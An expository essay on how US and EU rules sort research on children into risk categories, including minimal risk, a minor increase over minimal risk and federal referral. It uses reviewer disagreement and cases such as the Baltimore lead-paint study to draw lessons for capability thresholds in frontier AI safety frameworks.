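# Risk Categories in Research with Children and What Their Inconsistent Use Implies for AI Capability Thresholds

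## Review boards, AI safety frameworks and risk categories

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most medical and behavioral studies on people before they start. When the people are children, federal rules also require the board to place the research in one of four categories, based on how risky it is and whether it might help the child. Each category has its own conditions. The rules define the categories in words rather than numbers, and each board has to apply the definitions itself. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted a similar approach, publishing policies that call for stronger safeguards when a model's abilities cross a threshold.

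Boards do not always agree on which risk category a procedure belongs in. For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned the chairs of 188 boards in 2002 and asked them to classify an allergy skin test done purely for research on a healthy 11-year-old. Forty-three chairs called it minimal risk, the lowest category. Eighty-one called it a minor increase over minimal risk, the next category. Fifty-one rated it higher still, at a level a board may approve only if the test might help the child. The other 13 did not choose a category. About four in five of the chairs had at least six years' experience on a board.

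Experienced reviewers put the same familiar procedure in three different risk categories, under rules they knew. AI policies that rely on similar thresholds may be applied no more consistently, especially since the systems they cover are new.

### What a review board does, and why children get a ceiling on risk

A review board reads a study's plan, called the protocol, and decides whether the study may go ahead. The basic federal policy on research with human subjects is the Common Rule, which first appeared in 1991. It protects subjects mainly through board review, informed consent and the fair selection of subjects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). A board has at least five members. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Human Subjects Brief History*, they must include at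 least one scientist, one nonscientist and one person with no tie to the institution. Most boards belong to a hospital or university, though some are independent. The federal list from which Shah and colleagues drew part of their sample had 1,113 boards.

In research with adults, a review board checks that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and an adult who understands those risks may then consent to them for the sake of other people. A child usually has neither the legal right nor the maturity to do that. Parents can agree on the child's behalf, but the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research Involving Children* (1977) called this "permission" and reserved "consent" for what people decide about themselves. The child's own agreement is called "assent" and does not legally count as consent.

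Excluding children from research altogether would also put them at risk, because doctors would go on treating them with methods that nobody had tested on children, some of which do harm. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) gives the example of high-dose oxygen for premature infants, which was a standard therapy until research showed the damage it caused. Shah and colleagues estimate that about 70% of medicines lack sufficient data for use in children.

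The American rules settle this conflict with a limit on risk. If a study might help the child who takes part, a board can weigh the risk against that benefit, much as a doctor would. If it offers the child no benefit, the risk has to be low, however valuable the knowledge. The limit stands in for the consent a child cannot give, so much depends on how a board classifies the risk.

### From the National Commission to Subpart D

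Congress created the National Commission in July 1974 and told it, among other things, to work out when research with children is acceptable. The Commission reported in September 1977 with ten recommendations, four of which became the categories in use today. Its members adopted all of them unanimously except the one that allows a minor increase over minimal risk without benefit to the child. Commissioners Robert Cooke and Robert Turtle dissented from that one.

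What is now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a proposal in July 1978, received 127 comments and issued the final rule in March 1983. The rule, Subpart D of title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46), follows the Commission closely, with some changes. The Commission had wanted a national ethics board to examine any study outside the ordinary categories, and Congress to have a chance to act before such a study began. The 1983 rule gives the decision to the Secretary of HHS, who must first consult a panel of experts and allow public comment. The Commission had also recommended that a child's assent count from age seven, but HHS let review boards decide the age.

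The department also left boards a larger question, which was whether a risk was only a minor increase over minimal. Along with the 1978 proposal, it had asked how it could help boards judge this. Some respondents wanted no definition, because circumstances vary too much. Others objected to having the extra category unless the rule defined it. In HHS's *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (1983), the department replied that this judgment was an appropriate responsibility of the boards, and it issued no definition. The disagreement of 2002 was therefore partly about a distinction that the department had knowingly left to local judgment.

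Subpart D covers research that HHS conducts or funds. A drug company's privately funded trial falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which proposed its own safeguards in *Protection of Human Subjects; Proposed Establishment of Regulations* (1979). Matching rules took effect more than twenty years later. In the Children's Health Act of 2000, Congress gave HHS six months to bring all the research it regulates under the same protections. The FDA issued an interim rule in April 2001 and made it final in 2013 (Federal Register, 2013). That rule, 21 CFR 50 Subpart D, has the same four categories in nearly the same words. The main difference is in the highest category, where the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Safeguards for Children in Clinical Investigations* gives the final decision to the Commissioner of Food and Drugs.

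The categories have barely changed since. HHS made twelve amendments to Subpart D in October 2024, and its *Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2024) describes none of them as substantive. However, the definition of minimal risk is in Subpart A, the Common Rule, and HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of Subpart A that would clarify terminology and exempt more low-risk research. New wording there could shift the lowest threshold for children without any change to the rules on children.

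### The four categories

The table gives the conditions as they stand in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), which the 2024 amendments left intact.

| Section | Risk allowed | Benefit required | Whose permission | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal | None | One parent may be enough | Review board |
| 46.405 | More than minimal, if the expected benefit justifies it | A prospect of direct benefit to the child, with a balance of benefit and risk at least as good as the alternatives offer | One parent may be enough | Review board |
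| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal | None for the child, but likely knowledge of vital importance about the child's disorder or condition | Both parents | Review board |
| 46.407 | No stated limit, but the research must follow sound ethical principles | None for the child, but a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or relieve a serious problem affecting children | Both parents | Secretary of HHS, after a board refers the study |

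Where the table says both parents, one is enough if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or has no legal responsibility for the child. All four categories also require the assent of children capable of giving it. A board can dispense with assent when a study offers an important benefit that the child could not get elsewhere. Section 46.406 has the further condition that the procedure resemble what the children already experience in their medical, social or educational lives.

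Suppose researchers want to give the skin test to healthy children to learn how common an allergy is. A board that agrees with the 43 chairs can approve the study with one parent's permission. A board that agrees with the 81 needs permission from both parents, and it may be unable to approve the study even then, because section 46.406 requires knowledge about the subjects' own disorder or condition and healthy children may not have one. A board that agrees with the 51 cannot approve the study itself. It can only refer the study to the Secretary, and only if the research addresses a serious problem.

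Benefit matters as much as risk in this scheme because section 46.405 sets no fixed limit on risk. A board that finds a prospect of direct benefit can approve risks it would otherwise lack the authority to approve. The Commission told boards to evaluate the activities in a protocol individually as well as together, so that a helpful procedure could not be used to justify a risky one that offers no benefit. This practice is now known as component analysis.

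### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time. A typical framework identifies a few kinds of severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and describes a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which a model would make that harm markedly more likely. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain protections in place before releasing it, or in some cases before training it further. These protections might be tighter security against theft of the model, or filters that block dangerous requests.

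To apply the rule, the developer tests the model and compares the results with the description. The tests often measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Uplift is a matter of degree, like the risk of a skin test, so the framework has to set a threshold. The company that built the model and wants to sell it usually judges whether the model has crossed that threshold, whereas in research with children a committee with at least one outside member makes the equivalent judgment.

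### Three ways a category system can fail

When a system like this gives a bad or inconsistent result, the problem can be in any of three places, and each needs a different fix.

A threshold can permit too much or forbid too much even when everyone agrees on which side of it each case falls. One commenter on the 1978 proposal objected that minimal risk had once seemed to be the outer limit for research on children, yet the government was now proposing to allow studies that could not meet even the looser standard above it. Better-trained boards would not have answered that objection, because it concerned the rule itself. An AI threshold has the same fault if it requires safeguards only once a model can help trained biologists, when the real danger begins with what it can do for amateurs. Measures of agreement cannot detect this fault, because reviewers can all apply a badly placed threshold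 in the same way.

Reviewers can agree on the facts of a study and still disagree about which risk category it belongs in. Shah and colleagues asked review board chairs to classify a drug study with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and no other adverse effects. Of the chairs, 13 called it minimal risk, 56 a minor increase over minimal risk, and 111 more than a minor increase. Some of this disagreement could be factual, since federal rules define minimal risk partly by the risks of daily life, which a chair could misjudge. (Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that a child's car ride across town at rush hour carries about the same chance of death.) But much of the spread probably comes from the word "minor", for which the rules give no standard. An AI framework risks the same disagreement wherever its threshold depends on a word like "significant".

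**Reviewers estimate the risk differently.** Two boards may agree on what minimal risk means but disagree about how much a skin test frightens an 11-year-old. Shah and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the split over the skin test, since boards had little data on the anxiety it causes. Two teams testing an AI model can disagree in the same way if one gives the model better tools and more attempts, and so sees abilities that the other misses. Under the Commission's rule, a board that could not establish that a study was minimal risk should review it under the stricter categories. The rule does not resolve disagreements between boards that are each confident in their estimates.

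If the threshold between risk categories is in the wrong place, the rule needs to change, and if boards estimate risks differently, they need data. If they interpret a category differently, the natural remedy is a sharper definition, although the Institute of Medicine doubted that rewording the regulations would help much with their more subjective parts and asked for official guidance with worked examples. Choosing a remedy requires knowing which of these problems occurred, which a verdict of "minor increase" alone does not show. OHRP, the federal office that oversees the boards, only recommends in *Special Protections for Children as Research Subjects* that they write down why they chose a category.

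Disagreement between boards is also becoming harder to see. *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) notes that most federally funded studies running at several American sites must already use a single review board, and that the FDA plans the same requirement for the trials it regulates. This saves time, but it also means that a second board will rarely review the same protocol and classify it differently. It does not make the single board's reading or estimate more reliable, and two boards can still put similar studies in different categories. Likewise, when a developer alone judges its own model, nobody can tell from that one answer how far another competent judge would have differed.

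## Minimal risk

The other categories in the rules depend on the definition of minimal risk, because a "minor increase" means an increase over minimal risk. The Common Rule's definition, which dates from 1981, counts a risk as minimal when "the probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" expected from the research are "not greater in and of themselves" than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in "routine physical or psychological examinations or tests".

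### What the definition measures

The rule gives no formula for combining the probability of a harm with its magnitude, so a board has to decide whether a near-certain bruise is better or worse than a remote chance of kidney damage. The Institute of Medicine also wanted boards to consider how long a harm lasts and to add up the risks of repeated procedures. A single blood draw is normally minimal risk, but several needle sticks in a short period may not be.

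The National Commission's definition mentioned only harm. The regulation added discomfort, which includes brief, unpleasant experiences such as pain, nausea, embarrassment and fear. Most of the risks to a child in an allergy skin test are of this kind, and mortality statistics cannot show whether they exceed the discomforts of an ordinary day.

The most natural reading of "in and of themselves" is that a board should count only the risks that come from the study, not those the child faces anyway. If a child with leukemia fills in a questionnaire, for example, the risks of the leukemia do not count as risks of the questionnaire. In some studies, though, it is hard to tell which risks come from the research.

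The definition then compares a study's risks with those of daily life or routine examinations. Daily life includes everything from eating breakfast to playing football, and few board members know how often any of it injures a child. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman complained, in a passage that the Institute of Medicine quotes, that this standard explains something obscure by something more obscure. Routine examinations are easier to define because they involve fewer activities, and the risks vary less. At a checkup for a healthy child, a doctor may measure height, weight and blood pressure, take blood or urine, test hearing and vision, and give vaccinations. With an adolescent, the doctor also asks about sex and smoking. Read literally, the "or" in the definition means that a study meeting either standard is minimal risk, and the daily life standard will usually be easier to meet.

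Small changes to a procedure can move it across the minimal-risk threshold. *Pediatric Magnetic Resonance Research and the Minimal-Risk Standard* concludes that an MRI scan does not exceed minimal risk, but that adding sedation or a contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue show up better) does, because typical healthy children face nothing as risky in everyday life. The same scan may therefore be minimal risk for a child who can lie still but not for one who needs sedation.

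### Whose daily life

The Commission had tied both standards to healthy children, but the regulation left those words out. According to Różyńska (2025), in *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation*, officials feared that keeping them would rule out valuable research. The rule now names no group, but in the preamble, which explains the rule but is not part of it, the department referred to the daily life "of the subjects of the research".

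That phrase is the basis of the relative reading, under which a board compares a study's risks with those its own subjects already face. For example, if a child with cancer regularly has a needle put into the spine as part of treatment, one more such procedure done purely for research might count as minimal risk, though it would not for a healthy child.

The relative reading has some merit, because a familiar procedure may be less frightening and researchers can hardly study serious illness using only what happens at a healthy child's checkup. But the rules already account for familiarity in section 46.406, which allows a minor increase over minimal risk only if the procedure resembles what the children have experienced. Under the relative reading, familiarity would instead be a reason to call the risk minimal, which would remove the extra conditions attached to the higher category.

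Kopelman's main objection is that the most burdened children could be exposed to the most research risk. A child in a polluted neighborhood, or one undergoing harsh treatment, would have a higher limit than a child in a safe suburb. The Institute of Medicine agreed and, like several federal advisory committees, rejected the relative reading. It argued that this reading spreads the burdens of research unfairly and defeats the purpose of a rule meant to give children special protection. It also pointed out that children with unusually safe lives would have an unusually low limit, so the same study could be minimal risk in one school but not in another.

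The alternative is a uniform reading, which compares every study with the lives of average, healthy, normal children. Robert Nelson and Lainie Ross defended it in 2005 in a commentary whose title calls for "a single standard of research risk for all children". This standard fixes the amount of risk allowed, but the same procedure can still fall into different categories for different children. An injection into muscle is safe for most children but risky for a child with hemophilia, and something harmless to an eight-year-old may be dangerous for an infant.

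Applying the minimal-risk standard still requires deciding which parts of an average childhood count. One federal committee proposed counting the socially allowable risks that parents generally permit. The Institute of Medicine objected that many places permit spanking, so a researcher could argue that an experiment that involved hitting a child was minimal risk. The Institute also described a study in which healthy children aged six to ten spent a night in hospital, with two intravenous lines and hours of infusions. A board approved the study as minimal risk and mentioned in its minutes what a child might encounter while playing in traffic. The study was later reclassified as a minor increase over minimal risk.

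### The Baltimore lead-paint study

The choice of baseline mattered greatly in a study of lead paint in Baltimore. Dust and flakes from old lead paint can damage young children's brains, but removing all the lead often cost more than the house was worth, and some landlords abandoned their properties. In the early 1990s, researchers at the Kennedy Krieger Institute, associated with Johns Hopkins University, set out to test cheaper, partial repairs.

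The Court of Appeals of Maryland's *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* (2001) describes the study's design. Three groups of 25 houses were to get repairs costing up to $1,650, $3,500 or about $7,000. One comparison group was made up of houses already cleared of lead, and the other of modern houses presumed never to have had lead paint. For two years the researchers would measure lead in the houses' dust and in the blood of the children living in them. They encouraged landlords to rent the partly repaired houses to families with young children.

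Ericka Grimes was nine months old when her mother agreed to take part. Her blood lead was normal in April 1993. By September it was 32 micrograms per deciliter, which federal health officials classed as highly elevated. Dust samples the institute took in March had shown "hot spots" in the house, but it did not tell her mother until December. Her home seems to have been in the comparison group that was supposedly already clear of lead. Her family and another sued for negligence. The trial courts dismissed both cases, ruling that the institute owed the children no legal duty.

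The Court of Appeals reinstated the cases and declared that the study clearly involved more than minimal risk. It also held that no parent in Maryland could consent to a child taking part in research without therapeutic value if there was "any risk of injury or damage to the health of the subject".

The relative reading of minimal risk compares a study's risks with the daily lives of children in the same surroundings. Pollak, in *The Lead-Based Paint Abatement Repair & Maintenance Study in Baltimore* (2002), reports that about 95% of the city's housing predated the 1978 ban on lead in house paint. In the worst neighborhoods, up to 60% of the children tested had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, the level at which federal guidelines saw a possible risk. About two-thirds of the partly repaired houses were in the riskiest fifth of the city's census tracts. For children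 in those areas, a partly repaired house is no more dangerous than usual and probably safer, so the risk counts as minimal on this reading. The risk is plainly more than minimal if a child living with lead dust is compared with an average child in safe housing.

Pollak was general counsel of Johns Hopkins Medicine, so her account is a defense, but it does not depend only on the relative reading. She also argues that the study added no risk, because all of its repair methods had already been shown to reduce lead dust and no group was left in unrepaired houses. All the families in the cheapest repair group, and half of those in the middle one, were already living in their homes when enrollment began. Someone who accepts the uniform standard could still agree that the lead in those homes was not a risk of the research "in and of itself".

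This argument is weaker for families who moved into a vacant house after the repairs. Pollak says the institute approached them only after they had rented, and that the children had reportedly spent most of their lives in similar housing. However, the researchers had helped arrange for families like theirs to live there. Whether the study raised a child's risk depends on where the family would otherwise have lived, and the court had no trial evidence about this. Judge Irma Raker agreed that the cases should go back for trial, but objected that the majority had found the risk to be more than minimal on a thin record. The ruling is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the study was, but it shows how much a classification can depend on the life chosen for comparison.

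In 1992 the university's review board warned the researchers that federal guidelines restricted using children as controls if the children stood to gain nothing. The board suggested the researchers say that the children in modern houses would benefit by learning whether safe housing alone kept their lead levels acceptable. The Court of Appeals of Maryland saw this as an attempt to help the researchers get around the rules.

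In October 2001 the court explained that by "any risk" it had meant risk "beyond the minimal kind of risk that is inherent in any endeavor". Pollak reads this as adopting the federal definition in substance. The court's wording does not settle whose endeavors count, and the study's classification depended on that question. Scholars disagreed about how much research the ruling would stop. Kopelman was among those who thought studies of housing hazards could continue under it with some protocol changes, according to the National Academies' *Ethical Considerations for Research on Housing-Related Health Hazards Involving Children* (2005).

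### The European baseline

The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, adopted in 2014 and in force since January 2022, allows a drug trial that offers a child no direct benefit only if the risk and burden are minimal "in comparison with the standard treatment of the minor's condition". The baseline is the medical care that children with the same illness usually receive, rather than daily life or a checkup.

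Różyńska shows that this wording can be read as setting three different limits. Suppose the standard treatment for a disease seriously harms one child in a thousand. The regulation might allow a trial to carry about the same risk, require a far lower risk, or allow a slightly higher one. In 2017, the European Commission's expert group chose something close to the first limit when it recommended that the risk be "reasonably commensurate" with the treatment the children receive. The same document repeats the American definition, which refers to daily life and routine examinations, without explaining how the two standards relate.

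Różyńska argues that all three versions fail for the same reasons. Many conditions have no standard treatment, or have several with different risks, and a healthy volunteer has no condition to treat. Where a standard treatment exists, the limit on research risk is highest for the sickest children, because their treatment is the most dangerous. This is Kopelman's objection applied to a statute.

Her most basic complaint is that treatment is the wrong comparison. Doctors accept the dangers of chemotherapy because it may save the patient. When a trial offers the child no direct benefit, only the value of the research can justify its risks. A child's need for a dangerous drug does not make it acceptable to expose that child to a similar danger for someone else's sake.

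She also points out that the regulation treats pregnant and breastfeeding women differently. For them, a trial without direct benefit must pose "a minimal risk", which avoids the comparison with standard treatment but leaves ethics committees with no definition.

### Why daily life should count at all

Some authors would define minimal risk only by the sort of risk found in routine examinations. In 2005 the bioethicist David Resnik proposed dropping the reference to daily life from the American definition because he thought it caused most of the ambiguity. Kopelman (2004) also favors the routine-examination standard. It is attractive because boards can find out what happens at a checkup.

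Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, objects that a checkup is done for the child's own good, so its risks are not an obvious guide to the risks a child may bear for others. Różyńska uses the same logic to criticize the European rule. The objection seems less damaging here, though, because weighing a baby needs far less justification than chemotherapy.

In 1993, Benjamin Freedman, Abraham Fuks and Charles Weijer defended the daily-life standard by arguing that a review board should act as a conscientious parent would, allowing a child some risks and refusing others. They gave two reasons for using the risks of daily life as the guide. The first is that research risks partly replace ordinary ones, since a child who spends the morning in a clinic is not spending it on a bicycle. The second is that society has judged ordinary risks acceptable, as well as tolerating them.

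Binik finds both reasons incomplete. A drug can go on acting after a child has left the clinic and resumed everyday activities such as cycling, so the risks of the research add to those of daily life. And some children are bullied or abused every day, which nobody considers acceptable. She also doubts that we can rely on what good parents would do, because good parents disagree. James Mill taught his son John Stuart Greek at three and Latin at eight. The son became one of the most influential philosophers of his century, but he blamed his father's training for the severe depression he suffered at twenty.

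In *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children* (2014), Binik rejects the daily lives of both the research subjects and healthy children as the baseline for minimal risk. She proposes using children who are "not unduly burdened" by their daily lives. These children fare well, with good health, their biological needs met, interesting things to do, close relationships, time to play, bodily integrity and happiness. The proposal addresses a problem with the "healthy" standard, which can include a healthy child living in a war zone. But a board would have to agree on what a good childhood contains before it could estimate the risks of one, and that may be no easier than agreeing about the study.

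It also doesn't explain why the risks of a good childhood should be acceptable in research. The bioethicist David Wendler thinks that people tolerate everyday risks largely because they misjudge or ignore them, which is a poor reason to impose similar risks on a child. He would instead compare research with charitable activities, because in both a child does something for strangers. Binik replies that babies do no charity work, so his standard appears to exclude them from such research. She argues that families accept the risk of driving to the grocery store because they value the life those trips make possible, and that they would keep driving even if they learned the accident statistics. On this view, it is reasonable to accept the risks of daily life for the sake of a worthwhile way of living, and a community can regard medical research as part of it.

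### Putting numbers on daily life

Using daily life as the standard for minimal risk requires measuring the risks of daily life. Wendler and colleagues tried to do this in *JAMA* in 2005, using American data on accidents and injuries. They found that car trips carry the highest risk of death that healthy children ordinarily face. An average trip carried a risk of about 0.06 deaths per million for children up to 14 and about 0.4 per million for those aged 15 to 19. Riskier but still ordinary trips were about ten times as dangerous in each age group.

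To estimate the risk of nonfatal injuries, they looked at sports. Basketball led to about 1,900 injuries per million times played, including 180 broken bones and 58 permanent disabilities. They concluded that boards were often stricter than the federal definition required, but they also asked whether a definition that allowed risks like these always protected children well enough.

A review board still has to use the figures to decide whether a study's risk is minimal. For example, Shah and colleagues described to board chairs a drug study with a 10 in a million risk of death. Suppose the subjects are under 15 and an average child takes two car trips a day.

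| Yardstick | Chance of death in a car | The drug study by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One average trip | 0.06 per million | About 167 times as risky |
| One day (2 trips) | 0.12 per million | About 83 times as risky |
| One year (730 trips) | About 44 per million | Less than a quarter as risky |

The study carries about as much risk as 83 days of ordinary travel. It is therefore far above minimal risk when compared with a single trip or day of travel, but well below it when compared with a year. The definition refers to the risks of "daily life" and gives no period, so a board could defend either answer without getting any fact wrong.

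Comparing risks over equal lengths of time seems most sensible. If research is acceptable because it replaces ordinary activities, as Freedman and his coauthors argued, then an afternoon in a clinic should carry no more risk than an ordinary afternoon. By that reasoning, the risk of one dose of a drug shouldn't be compared with the risk of a year of car travel, because the child will still do that travel. A year-long study is harder to judge because it takes up only part of the child's time.

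The choice of trip matters almost as much. Using a riskier but still ordinary trip, at 0.6 deaths per million, lowers the ratio from 167 to about 17. The drug study would be no riskier than a single car ride under the rush-hour estimate that Shah and colleagues cited. A board relying on that estimate would reach the opposite verdict from a board relying on the 2005 average, which is far lower.

The kind of harm matters too. If the drug carried a 10 in a million chance of permanent disability instead of death, it would be safer than one game of basketball.

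### Whether any fixed set of risks can define the term

All of these proposals try to define minimal risk by comparing it with the right set of other risks. In 2017 John Rossi and Robert Nelson argued that this strategy is mistaken. In their view, calling a risk minimal is partly a moral judgment about what it is acceptable to ask of a child who gets nothing in return. A list of activities or accident rates can't replace that judgment, because someone first has to decide which activities are the right comparison. They also doubted that such definitions would end the disagreement in practice, and preferred that boards deliberate openly about each case.

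The car-trip example supports much of this. The accident data did not determine whether to count by the trip or by the year, and the reason for preferring equal lengths of time was moral. The same applies to the choice between average children and children in lead-painted houses. Definitions can still help. A rule that specified healthy children and equal periods of time would leave room for judgment, but it would exclude some of the readings that now lead boards to opposite answers.

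Różyńska opposes leaving the matter to committees alone. Deliberation is flexible and takes account of each project, but she cites studies suggesting that without guidance it produces arbitrary differences that leave children in similar trials unequally protected. She wants a clear definition with examples of procedures that meet it. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* reports on a consensus conference whose participants accepted that the American definition is ambiguous and that boards apply it inconsistently, but advised against rewriting it. They thought the ambiguity protected boards from rigid interpretation, and that trying to change the wording through legislation could start a political fight over the definition.

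## A minor increase over minimal risk, and referral beyond it

Section 46.406 lets a review board approve slightly more than minimal risk for a procedure that offers the child no direct benefit, such as a bone marrow sample taken purely for research. The Institute of Medicine points out that the rules have no matching category for adults, who can decide for themselves whether to accept a larger risk. The National Commission argued that a foreseeable benefit to "an identifiable class of children" could justify a small extra risk to the subjects.

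The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit* requires the board to find that the risk is a minor increase over minimal risk. The procedure must involve experiences "reasonably commensurate" with those the child already has or can expect, and it must be likely to yield knowledge "of vital importance" about the child's own disorder or condition. The rules do not define "minor", "commensurate", "vital", "disorder" or "condition".

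The Institute of Medicine interpreted these words in 2004. A year later the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, approved its own interpretation. SACHRP's *Recommendations regarding risk in research involving children* largely follows the Institute but gives more examples. Boards are not bound by either interpretation. In 2011, *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* criticized HHS and the FDA for still not having turned SACHRP's recommendations into official guidance.

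### How much is minor

The Institute of Medicine endorsed the view that a minor increase means "just a bit more" than minimal risk, and that the limit is the same however ill the child is. This discourages boards from interpreting the category generously, but they still have to decide how much additional risk it allows.

SACHRP gave boards more specific criteria. The likelihood and size of the harm must be only slightly above minimal, any harm must be temporary and reversible, and there must be almost no chance that a child will find the pain or distress severe. Researchers must support these claims with evidence beyond their own opinion. The risk category can also depend on who performs the procedure. SACHRP suggested that a spinal tap might be a minor increase over minimal risk when an experienced physician with a good record performs it, but more than that when a novice intern does.

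The requirement that harm be reversible, if read literally, would exclude the drug study with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, which 56 of the chairs surveyed by Shah and colleagues called a minor increase over minimal risk. But SACHRP also accepted that researchers often cannot rule out every severe event, so boards must still judge how unlikely death has to be.

SACHRP's main worked example is a study of how diabetes develops in obese children. The study would use an insulin clamp, in which researchers run insulin into one arm and glucose into the other for four hours. SACHRP used a 1 in 500 chance of low blood sugar to illustrate a risk that might be only slightly more than minimal, because staff could treat it quickly with glucose. That is about the chance of an injury in one game of basketball, according to figures Wendler and colleagues published in 2005. A board that used sports to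 judge the risks of daily life could argue that this particular risk was minimal.

The example also conflicts with SACHRP's definition of minimal risk. SACHRP told boards to use the lives and checkups of average, healthy children as the baseline, but when discussing the insulin study, it referred to routine examinations "for obese children".

### Which children have a condition

Some people take "disorder or condition" to mean only an illness, injury or defect. The Institute of Medicine thought this too narrow because it would hinder research on preventing future illness in healthy children. SACHRP's predecessor, by contrast, had counted infancy, adolescence and poverty as conditions. The Institute objected that if almost any characteristic qualifies, the line between sections 46.404 and 46.406 means very little, and researchers could single out poor children for extra risk.

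The Institute defines a condition as a specific characteristic that established evidence has shown to harm children's health or raise their risk of a future health problem, and SACHRP adopted this definition almost word for word. A child at risk of diabetes can therefore have a condition while feeling well.

Researchers wanted to test whether oral insulin could prevent type 1 diabetes in children who had a relative with the disease and high levels of the antibodies that predict it. According to *Overcoming burdens*, 14 review boards had already approved the trial when the next one considered it in 2007. That board thought that children who were not ill had no condition, and that if they did have one, the sugary drink used in the screening test would be dangerous. It planned to refer the study to the federal government.

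The investigator appealed and included a statement in which the federal institute funding the trial supported the broader reading of "condition". The investigator also noted that a child weighing 35 kilograms would swallow 61 grams of glucose in the test, slightly less than a medium orange drink from McDonald's contains. The board dropped the referral and approved the study six months after the investigator first submitted it.

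A healthy brother without the antibodies is a harder case. Having a sibling with type 1 diabetes raises his own risk somewhat, and the definition sets no minimum increase. But the research must produce vital knowledge about his condition as well as his sister's. SACHRP discussed a similar problem with uninfected babies whose mothers have HIV. It thought they could join a study designed partly to learn how they had resisted the virus, since "not being infected" despite the mother's illness could be their condition, but they could not join merely as a comparison group. By the same reasoning, the brother might qualify for a study of why he had stayed well but not for one that used him only as a control, even if the procedure and its risk were identical.

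SACHRP also allowed a child's surroundings to count toward eligibility under section 46.406. Healthy children in a region with malaria could take part in a malaria vaccine study because living there puts them at risk. Dangerous surroundings can therefore make a child eligible for the category above minimal risk, even though SACHRP had insisted that they must never raise the limit for minimal risk itself. The Institute of Medicine tried to contain this problem by asking boards to confirm that a study does not unjustly burden a group because of its social circumstances.

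### Vital knowledge and parental permission

Most researchers believe their own work is vital. SACHRP therefore asked for "clear and significant scientific evidence" that a study would help explain, prevent, diagnose or treat the condition. It admitted that boards would have to judge what counts as clear.

The Institute of Medicine noticed that section 46.407, which covers studies a board cannot approve, has a looser test. Such a study need only offer a reasonable opportunity to "further" the understanding, prevention or alleviation of a serious problem. The Institute thought it wrong to set a lower standard for more exceptional research, and wanted federal reviewers to require vital importance too.

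Because section 46.406 normally requires permission from both parents, either one can keep the child out of the study. Under HHS guidance, if the board requires the child's assent, the child's refusal prevails over the parents' permission. If the child is a ward of the state, the board must also arrange for an independent advocate.

### Experiences commensurate with the child's own

Doctors treating leukemia often perform lumbar punctures, inserting a needle into the lower back to take spinal fluid or deliver drugs. Suppose researchers want to perform one more on a child with leukemia, purely to study the disease. SACHRP's predecessor rated a single lumbar puncture as a minor increase over minimal risk. The child knows the procedure and has the disease under study, so a board could approve the study if it was likely to yield vital knowledge. The board could not approve the same procedure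 on a child with asthma for a study of asthma. The risk might be no greater, but the procedure would be unlike anything in that child's ordinary care.

The National Commission included this requirement partly so that children could decide based on some familiarity with what would happen to them. But a child who has had many lumbar punctures may dread the next one, and the Institute of Medicine advised researchers to ask about this rather than assume that experience makes the procedure easier.

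Critics worry that the clause lets sick children bear more risk because they have already suffered more. For a child used to painful and dangerous treatment, a wide range of research procedures would count as "commensurate" with the child's experience, and researchers could use the treatment to justify equally dangerous research.

The Institute replied that the clause compares experiences, whereas the rules on research with prisoners explicitly compare risks. A lumbar puncture may be familiar to a child with leukemia, but its risk must still be no more than a minor increase over the risks of a healthy child's life. SACHRP agreed that boards should settle the level of risk before considering any other condition. On its reading, the clause can only exclude children from a study. A board might, for example, have to leave out children unfamiliar with the procedure, even when the risk is only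 a minor increase.

These replies rebut the claim that familiarity raises the limit, but they do not remove the inequality between sick and healthy children, which comes from the separate requirement of a disorder or condition. A board can approve a minor increase for the child with leukemia but only minimal risk for a healthy classmate. The best defense of that difference is that some childhood diseases can be studied only in children who have them, and that those children stand to gain from the results as a group, although the child who has the lumbar puncture may gain nothing.

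Some boards also seem not to separate risk from familiarity. In the survey by Shah and colleagues, 32% of chairs classed a lumbar puncture without sedation as a minor increase over minimal risk when the child was ill, compared with 16% when the child was healthy.

The word "expected" can also be stretched. To show that the insulin clamp was commensurate, SACHRP compared the glucose infusion with a vaccination or blood test, and suggested that obese children might need insulin pumps if they later developed diabetes, which many never will. If a board may count treatments for illnesses a child might get, the clause excludes much less.

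### How a referral works

A board that finds no ordinary category for a study can reject it or refer it under section 46.407. The process described in HHS guidance from 2005 applies to research that the department conducts or funds:

1. The board records why the study fails the other three categories, and finds that it offers a reasonable opportunity to address a serious problem affecting children. Everything else, including the permission forms, must already comply with the rules.
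2. The institution sends the file to OHRP. The office can ask for more information, suggest that the board reconsider one of the ordinary categories, or accept the referral.
3. OHRP recruits child advocates and experts in fields such as medicine, ethics and law. It publishes the protocol and the relevant board minutes, and usually accepts public comments for 60 days. If the institution or the investigator will not release these papers, the review may have to stop.
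4. The panel meets in public, and each member writes a separate recommendation. OHRP then has 90 days to prepare its own.
5. The Assistant Secretary for Health decides on the Secretary's behalf. The study may go ahead as it stands, go ahead with changes, or fail. The Assistant Secretary may also conclude that it fitted an ordinary category all along.

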